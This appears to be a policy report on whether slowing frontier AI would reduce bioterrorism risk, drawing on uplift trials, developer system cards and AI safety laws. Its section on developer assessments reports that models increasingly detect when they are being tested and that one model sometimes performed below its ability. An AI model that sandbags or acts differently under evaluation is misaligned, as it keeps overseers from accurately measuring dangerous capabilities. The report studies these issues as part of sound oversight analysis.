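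A stricter proposal would gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year.

None of these estimates covers when AI will be able to help someone make a pathogen. But suppose each measure delayed that ability by its estimated amount without delaying defences. In the earlier example of an eight-year vulnerable period with a 1 percent yearly chance of attack, a five-month delay would lower the total risk from 7.7 to 7.3 percent, and a one-year delay would lower it to 6.8 percent. If AI can already give that help, slowing the frontier would only keep attackers from getting better help.

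The waiting period is also weak as a measure against misuse because it restricts how a company uses a new model in its own research. It would not by itself stop the company from selling that model to the public on the first day. Amodei's mandatory testing and the power to block a release would address terrorism much more directly.

Supporters of restriction also argue that nobody can recall a capability after its release. Anthropic raised the danger of biological attacks in a July statement on open-weight models that Willison quotes, though the company denied ever having advocated a ban on them. Irreversibility is the strongest reason for caution about misuse, but it is a reason to control releases rather than slow development, because a company can keep training while it withholds a model.

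If a spy copies an unreleased model, the developer cannot recall it, just as it could not recall a publicly released model. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that frontier companies are not on course to protect their models from a hostile government, and that pacing would give them time to do so. Better security may reduce the risk of misuse more than a few months' delay in capabilities would.

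### If the leader slows and others do not

Johnson objects that rivals would catch up, and Amodei shares part of this worry. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic has also urged the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

Estimates of the American lead over China are mostly in months. In an older analysis, the AI Futures Project put China 3 to 6 months behind, even though the United States had five times as much computing power, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. It warned that China could catch up, or even lead, if it concentrated its chips in one project more effectively than the United States did. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, Chinese companies are about six months behind in mid-2026 and only two months behind after China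 steals an American model. A commenter replying to Abu Baker (2026) in the LessWrong thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* compared the scenario's six-month figure with actual models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in China on 23 October, had a benchmark score that an American model first exceeded on 23 April, six months earlier. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

A rival that is six months behind may take more or less than six months to catch up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The second period depends on chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research. It is also how long a government could pause development before its rival caught up.

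A two-month delay would fit within a six-month lead, but a one-year delay would not unless Chinese companies also slowed down. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think these companies would slow somewhat, because they would have less American work to copy. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and may also steal algorithms and models.

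The important date for misuse by individuals is when a model with a dangerous ability becomes publicly available, whatever country it comes from. Suppose the leading company would reach that ability in month 12, and a foreign company would release an open-weight model with it in month 18. The effect of a slowdown would then depend on how much the foreign company relies on the leading one.

| What happens | Leader reaches the ability | Anyone can download it | Warning time |
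|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Leader takes 4 months longer; follower relies on copying | Month 16 | Month 22 | 6 months |
| Leader takes 4 months longer; follower is independent | Month 16 | Month 18 | 2 months |
| Leader takes 8 months longer; follower is independent | Month 20 | Month 18 | None |

If the follower relies on copying, attackers wait four months longer. If the follower is independent, attackers are not delayed, and defenders get less warning because they can no longer see the ability in the leader's model well in advance. These dates are invented, and the real effect probably falls between the two cases. A government that prepared before any model had the ability would depend less on the warning. Even so, a slowdown in one country can leave the risk of bioterrorism unchanged or slightly higher, which makes the international step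 in Amodei's plan much more important for misuse than the domestic ones.

That step faces suspicion in China. The experts Qi quotes in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, see calls for pacing as another attempt to contain China's AI industry. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for AI incidents.

Parrack responds to the fear of falling behind by arguing that the United States' few months' lead in research matters less than its advantage in chips. The United States has about nine times China's AI computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. It could therefore give up part of its lead to work on safety and regain it later. The advantage would shrink if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its chips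 and the United States did not.

This argument matters most for autonomous weapons. Parrack expects the United States to be able to field several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker, even if both sides' models are equally good. Parrack defines pacing as limiting research while letting governments and businesses keep using the AI they have. Pacing would therefore do little to stop either army from building weapons with existing software. A rival that kept improving its models might gain some advantage in planning or targeting, but would still need factories to turn that advantage into large numbers of weapons.

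### Unused computing power and lost defences

Another objection is that if companies stop training during a pause but keep buying chips, they could make a sudden jump in capability when it ends. The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a similar argument against the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. A sudden jump would make misuse harder to defend against than steady progress to the same level, because defenders would see fewer intermediate models and have less time to react to each.

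Larsen and Dean's plan would keep chips in use. In their illustration, the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent and the share for classifiers that detect misuse rises from 4 to 11 percent. An independent auditor would check the figures. Capabilities could still jump if a company moved the chips back to research soon after the cap ended, but raising the cap gradually would reduce that danger.

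People who favour acceleration worry more about what defenders would lose from a slowdown. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen urged governments to use AI for biological defence and for hunting terrorists. Amodei agrees that AI is likely to be among the best tools against its own misuse, and Anthropic says its models did much of the work of finding over 18,000 security flaws, since fixed, in its own systems.

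Finding flaws is a large part of defending software, whereas biological defenders must also test and manufacture the drugs they discover. A slowdown would therefore hinder biological defenders, but probably less than it would hinder cybersecurity teams. A slowdown that moves computing power from research to customers would give vaccine developers more access to today's models but make them wait longer for better ones. One that holds back a finished model would keep it from both attackers and vaccine developers, unless the company gives trusted users access.

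### Regulatory capture and smaller models

Sacks argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. He also objects to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model. He puts the threshold at about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

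Amodei's outline applies only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of the complaint about cost. But this limits what the rules could do about misuse, since an attacker may not need a frontier model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A law would have to cover these models to reach many of those an attacker might choose, but it would then impose the costs that Sacks describes. If Amodei's main aim were to prevent bioterrorism, he would probably have to accept more of Sacks's objection.

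*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic has since shown that a company can take some steps alone. But voluntary restraint works poorly against misuse, because an attacker can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that every company complies, though an American law would not bind foreign developers.

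### Models that only their makers use

VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Withholding such a model keeps it from attackers unless someone steals it, but it also keeps doctors, biosecurity researchers and officials from discovering what the model can do. If companies go on using stronger models in private, the public may first learn of a dangerous ability when a less careful competitor releases a model that has it.

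Much then depends on disclosure, as an example from cryptography shows. On 30 November Anthropic revealed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group, which they could do only because Anthropic told them. Public disclosure of a discovery about pathogens would be harder because the details might help an attacker, so a company would have to warn health authorities in confidence.

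Amodei's legislation would partly address this problem by requiring companies to assess models before using them internally and to disclose serious incidents. Evaluators inside the companies would also see models that the public could not. Until such a law exists, outsiders may wait longer than the company to use a new model. Under Anthropic's voluntary rules, its researchers can use a new frontier model to build stronger ones after 14 days, but the company can't release the model generally until its misuse classifiers are good enough, and it has set no date for that.

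## Experiments on how much AI helps people with dangerous biology

Slowing AI reduces the risk of a biological attack only if better models make such attacks easier. For several years, most of the evidence on whether they do came from written tests of AI models and from exercises in which people drafted plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers, of which only Anthropic had run a controlled trial with people by July 2025. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, but did not have to carry out any of it. One group had only the internet, and another could also use Claude without its safeguards.

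When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections against helping with biological weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that other companies took similar steps that year for the same reason. In June 2025, researchers began to test Opus 4 and its rivals in a real laboratory.

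### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 adults around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about four in five came from science, engineering or mathematics. All took a four-hour course in using large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to work in the laboratory with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with misuse classifiers switched off, and 76 to a comparison group that had the ordinary internet, including Google and YouTube, with AI tools blocked.

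Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that the products would not be dangerous, even together. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They worked alone and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

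Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, the number of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it did so. The table compares the completion rates with those the researchers assumed when planning the trial and those predicted by a panel of subject experts and superforecasters.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
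|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks, planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Three central tasks, panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Three central tasks, actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, people who attended throughout | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but reached it among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes any one positive result more likely to be due to chance.

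Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. AI users were more likely to get started and got further before they got stuck. With more time, they might have completed more tasks, or the same obstacles might still have stopped them.

### What "no significant difference" means

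There were only nine successes in total, so chance could easily have hidden a real effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to AI making success more than two and a half times as likely.

Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, their trial would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power). For a tripling of the odds, the chance was 73 percent. The results do make it unlikely that AI has the very large effect some people feared, in which a chatbot turns most novices into competent virologists within weeks.

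After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86 percent chance that AI helped at all. The 1.4 figure is the best single estimate of uplift from mid-2025 models, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

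A modest gain on each task could become a large one over a long process. If five independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all five would become about 5.4 times as likely. There was no sign in the trial that gains multiplied this way, since the same model's estimate of the gain for the three central tasks together was only 1.32. People who are good at one task tend to be good at the next, so the steps are not independent.

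A 1.4-fold uplift would raise the risk only moderately under the earlier formula for many potential attackers. If it increased the number of capable people from 10,000 to 14,000, the chance of an attack over ten years would rise from about 1 percent to 1.4 percent. The case for urgency thus depends on whether uplift has grown since 2025.

AI probably helps more now than it did in the study by Hong and colleagues, though nobody has measured how much more. The participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Those models mainly answered questions. Current models can carry out long computer tasks on their own and operate specialised software, and many more people now know how to work with them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

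### Why good test scores did not help novices more

Written tests would have suggested a much larger effect. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, consists of virology questions that include images. Expert virologists score 22 percent on average. Anthropic reports 58 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in 2026, and similar scores for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5. When the company reran the test in a slightly different format, the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 reversed. The test has become too coarse to show whether each new model is more dangerous than the last.

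For their trial, Hong and colleagues chose models partly because they had done well on this test and others like it. These models outscored experts on written tests but gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, so a high score does not establish that a novice could use a model to produce a virus.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, and they know the technical terms and include the details that matter. A novice may not know what to ask, may leave out a fact that would have changed the answer, and is less likely to notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Practice with AI did not obviously help either, since the people who used it most were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

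A second explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practising or watching others and cannot fully put into words. Someone growing cells has to keep everything sterile and learn to recognise healthy cells by eye. Video can show movements that text can only describe, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a group that had money and education but failed to make an effective biological weapon. It had scientifically trained members, its own laboratories and several years to experiment. In the early 1990s its members tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and they sprayed the results over parts of Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died from these attacks. The cult's chemical attacks were far deadlier, with the nerve agent sarin killing several people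 in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Aum's failures show that instructions and equipment are not enough, but they do not prove that AI would have been useless to the cult. Scientists later identified its anthrax as a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not cause the disease. A knowledgeable adviser might have noticed the problem, but Aum could hardly have consulted an outside expert without risking exposure. An AI model without safeguards would have removed that risk. It would not have given the cult's members practical laboratory skills or made them willing to tell their leader that something had gone wrong.

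The laboratory trial also complicates the argument from tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. They had far more trouble assembling DNA, a task for which the AI models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. That information can be written down, and better models, or models connected to specialised software, are likely to stop making such mistakes. Progress in AI could therefore remove some of the obstacles in the trial even if AI never teaches anyone hands-on laboratory skills.

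### What developers report about current models

Developers assess the biological abilities of new frontier models before releasing them, and some laws now require these assessments. Anthropic uses two capability thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

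Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached the first threshold but not the second. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 the same way. The company says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, so it applies the stronger safeguards as a precaution. No trial has shown that novices succeed with these models.

The evidence on CB-2 comes mainly from experts who test the models. Specialists in biology and biological defence rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. They found it very good at reviewing literature, but it rarely produced new ideas. Some of its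 figures turned out to be guesses, and it understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it.

That last weakness affects novices more than experts. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to question the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A model that is sometimes wrong can therefore still be very useful to a trained scientist, even if it is a poor guide for an amateur.

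In another exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how crops could resist an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With AI, a capable biologist could apparently do much of the planning that used to require a specialist. However, the exercise was very small and had no comparison group without AI.

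Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did somewhat better in similar exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's findings. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what the teams had done in 16 hours. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in time without AI. But no plan so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

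Claims that a task would have been impossible without AI deserve some suspicion. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Estimates of time saved have a similar weakness when no comparison group does the work without AI.

OpenAI has reached a comparable position. It rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The next level is Critical, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for each level. SecureBio independently tested the larger model before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but finds no distinct step change in biology. SecureBio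 also found that an early version without the external classifiers rarely refused one type of dangerous request, and OpenAI corrected this before the launch.

The latest assessments by two leading companies and one outside tester point to gradual improvement. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2 but is not convinced that the same methods would detect a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive tests with people.

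The tests could also underestimate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed. Anthropic found that even a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual safeguards sometimes refused questions or performed below its ability, though the company doubts that this changed its conclusions.

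Anthropic had already called the CB-2 decision much less clear than before with Mythos 5, an earlier model. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The premise behind pacing is fairly well supported for such attackers, because they already have the skill to use a better model's output. The evidence for novices is weaker, which is a problem for the usual argument about bioterrorism, since that argument is mostly about the many people who have a motive but no skill.

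### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are a separate problem. Many of them work with genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary language, so someone without training would not know what to ask for or how to test the result. These tools mainly help experts, and might one day help them design something more dangerous than what exists in nature.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2 percent have any documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards are frontier language models such as GPT and Claude. Excluding frontier language models, 1.4 percent of the biological models, or fewer than 20, have a documented safeguard. Only 2.5 percent of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release.

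Epoch AI, a research group, found these models by searching scientific papers. It mostly used AI to extract the details, but its staff checked every reported safeguard by hand. The count leaves out any safeguards that developers never wrote about, and the group did not assess whether the reported ones work.

Many of these models probably have little to offer an attacker, so a low percentage is not alarming in itself. The two largest categories are models that design proteins and models that design small molecules, mostly for medicine. Models that predict the properties of pathogens are a smaller group. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that a catalogue can record a model's size and safeguards without showing what the model enables someone to do. Few published tests measure this. Size is also a poor guide, because larger biological models do not consistently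 outperform smaller ones.

Biological AI models limit what slowing frontier AI development could achieve. Universities produce most of these models, and Epoch AI estimates that even the largest took about a hundredth of the computing power of a frontier model. A rule that applies only to the biggest AI companies would miss nearly all of them. A cap on computing power would hardly slow them, because their main constraint is a shortage of good data. Restricting access to the most sensitive pathogen data would probably do more.

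Frontier models could still change who can use biological design tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how an AI agent might choose a suitable tool, run it and explain the output to someone who couldn't use the tool alone. In tests, agents can already do the first parts of this. If they become reliable, the distinction between chatbots for novices and design tools for experts will be much less useful, and slower development of frontier models would also delay wider access to the design tools.

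### How far the sceptics are right

People who doubt that AI has made biological attacks much easier can point to expectations that proved too high. The laboratory trial's planners and the panel of forecasters both expected AI to double the success rate. They also expected many more people in each group to succeed than did. Participants had advantages that few terrorists have, including a working laboratory, an inventory of materials and no need to hide. They also did not have to obtain anything illegally or combine the separate tasks into one project. Even so, 144 of the 153 failed to complete the three central tasks.

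The sceptics have a strong case about people working alone for a few weeks with mid-2025 models, but a weaker one about a small group with some training, more time and a current model, which is a more realistic picture of a serious attempt. Five novices completed the central tasks with only the internet, so part of the danger would remain however slowly AI advanced.

The gap between advice and laboratory work may also narrow. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. The test used harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, so it cannot show what would happen with real cells. But if automated equipment does more of the handling, a user will need less tacit knowledge.

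### A trial that would measure current uplift

A new trial would need to assign participants at random to at least three groups: one with the internet alone, one with the models of mid-2025 and one with current models and agents. Comparing the last two would show how much a year or more of AI progress had added, which is what matters for pacing. All groups would work with harmless substitutes, and the models' safeguards would be off so that the trial measured the models' ability and not their safeguards. The trial should include trained biologists and small teams as well as novices, because developers' tests suggest that skilled people gain more.

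Such a trial would also need many more participants, or a better measure of success. By the formula Hong and colleagues used to plan for 75 people per group, a trial would need about 350 per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Detecting a 1.4-fold rise from the same starting point would take about 1,800 per group. Counting how many steps each person completes would cost far less than recruiting that many people, provided the researchers chose the steps in advance. Giving people enough time for more of them to finish would also cost far less.

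Such a trial is slow compared with AI development. The 2025 trial held its last session on 22 August, and the paper appeared the following February, by which time the companies had replaced the models it tested. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would leave time for eight weeks of laboratory work only if the participants, materials and analysis plan were ready on the day the model was finished.

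## Laws that make AI developers assess weapons risks

AI companies first tested their models for biological dangers voluntarily. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to assess such risks, and New York will do so from January 2027. None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. They could still reduce misuse by making companies add safeguards before releasing a model, or by giving governments warning of what new models can do.

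### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it defines broadly as large-scale harm to things like public health and safety. The Act's preamble includes the risk that a model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the category. Companies must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

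A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Signatories assess four risks for each model, including help with those weapons. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report when they put a model on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but must still comply with the Act.

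California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, 2025). Most of the law's duties (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

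SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in property damage, in one incident. A model could do so, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The casualty threshold is far below the million deaths that Saeri and colleagues used, so the law also covers attacks that could never become a pandemic.

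The definition excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion may matter because AI often helps people by gathering and explaining scattered publications. A developer could argue that such an explanation adds nothing new, and a prosecutor could reply that no public source offers it in that form.

New York's RAISE Act has become much more like California's law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendments removed a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align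 More Closely with California*, so a company will owe at most $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California |
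| Weapons risk | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Expert-level help with such a weapon, if over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage could follow | Similar to California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure models | Publish and follow a framework, summarise assessments, report incidents | Similar, with faster incident reports |
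| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could owe up to $600 million in fines under the EU's law, compared with up to $1 million per violation under California's.

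These laws largely do not cover autonomous weapons. The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

### Where developers judge themselves

SB 53 requires a company to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but lets the company choose them. Anthropic, for example, assessed the biological risk of Claude Opus 5.5 against its own CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known weapons. It chose the tests and interpreted the results. When the results left it unsure, it applied stronger safeguards of its own design and decided that they were good enough to release the model.

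Anthropic interpreted uncertain results cautiously. Another company could lawfully set a higher threshold, or conclude from the same results that its model was safe. SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a model just because it is dangerous. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its risks, but a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.

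This arrangement gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company can be fined for omitting a specific safeguard it promised, but it is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to use its judgment. A company is also allowed to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

In an early dispute over cybersecurity in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Its defence relied on its own interpretation of a rule it had written and its own assessment of the model.

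Companies that sign the EU's code also set their own risk levels, but outsiders have more influence than under California's SB 53. Signatories must generally bring in independent evaluators. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. California has no comparable power under SB 53.

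### Whether the laws have had an effect

The published frameworks are weak evidence that the laws work, because most leading companies had them before the laws required them. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53 and said the law was meant to make reporting consistent. Anthropic added its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, before the EU's or California's requirements took effect. Companies may have been preparing for regulation, since the EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024. But they also had other reasons to act, including their own test results and the damage an attack would do to their reputation.

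Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework faced little more than criticism. Under California law, a large developer that does so now risks a lawsuit. This gives developers more reason to follow their frameworks, although a fine of a million dollars is small compared with the revenue from a leading model.

As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined anyone under these provisions. Companies may be complying, or regulators may not have found the violations. Outside reviewers can compare a company's published reports with its framework, but they can't tell from the documents whether a safeguard would stop a determined attacker.

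California will publish its first yearly summary of safety incidents in 2027, but it may include little about misuse. If someone got substantial help with a weapon from a frontier model and the police arrested them before anyone was hurt, the developer would not have to report it, because weapons incidents are reportable only if they cause actual harm. The theft of a model also counts only if it leads to death or injury. A year without reported incidents could therefore include several near misses.

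Better evidence would come from independent testers who repeatedly tried to get dangerous help from models the laws cover and from models they do not. If the covered models became harder to misuse after the laws took effect and the others did not, the laws would be part of the reason. SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to correct a weakness before the launch. But SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses outside testers, so OpenAI might well have done the same without the law.

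### A forecast of what safeguards could achieve

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. They gave the chance of such an epidemic in 2028, first without any special assumption and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports these medians for the experts:

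| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The fall to 0.4 percent starts from 1.25 percent, because the two highest figures come from different scenarios. The safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added in the influenza scenario. They include protection against "jailbreaks", which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and a requirement that frontier models stay closed. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA to screen their customers and orders.

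Both the increase and the reduction are the experts' estimates for a hypothetical future, and they underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most expected it to match the best virologists on the test only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so in April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply that the risk is already about 1.5 percent a year. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to doubt this, because high scores on the virology test did not lead to much measurable help for novices. Forecasters had also greatly overestimated how many of those novices would succeed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. A scenario in which half of all non-experts synthesise influenza is much more extreme than anything the trial found.

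The study is also poor evidence for the existing laws, which do not require the safeguards it considers. The EU, California and New York all allow developers to release open-weight frontier models, and none of their laws covers DNA orders. The 0.4 percent estimate assumes controls on both AI and DNA, so it does not show what controls on AI alone would achieve.

### The federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading bill in Congress, would give outsiders more power to check a company's judgment. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives in July. It defines catastrophic risk much as California does, but requires more of the biggest developers, those with over 5 billion dollars in revenue and at least 10 billion in AI spending over three years. Federally licensed organisations would assess whether these developers' precautions were adequate. The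 bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, which could be renewed. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison. The bill would also require companies to report any theft of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt.

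King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because the licensed assessors could change their methods as AI changed, whereas technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. The assessors would need enough expertise to challenge the companies. The sponsors are evidently also worried that the assessors will depend on the industry, since the bill requires assessors to disclose their funding and Congress's auditors to review the assessors' independence every year.

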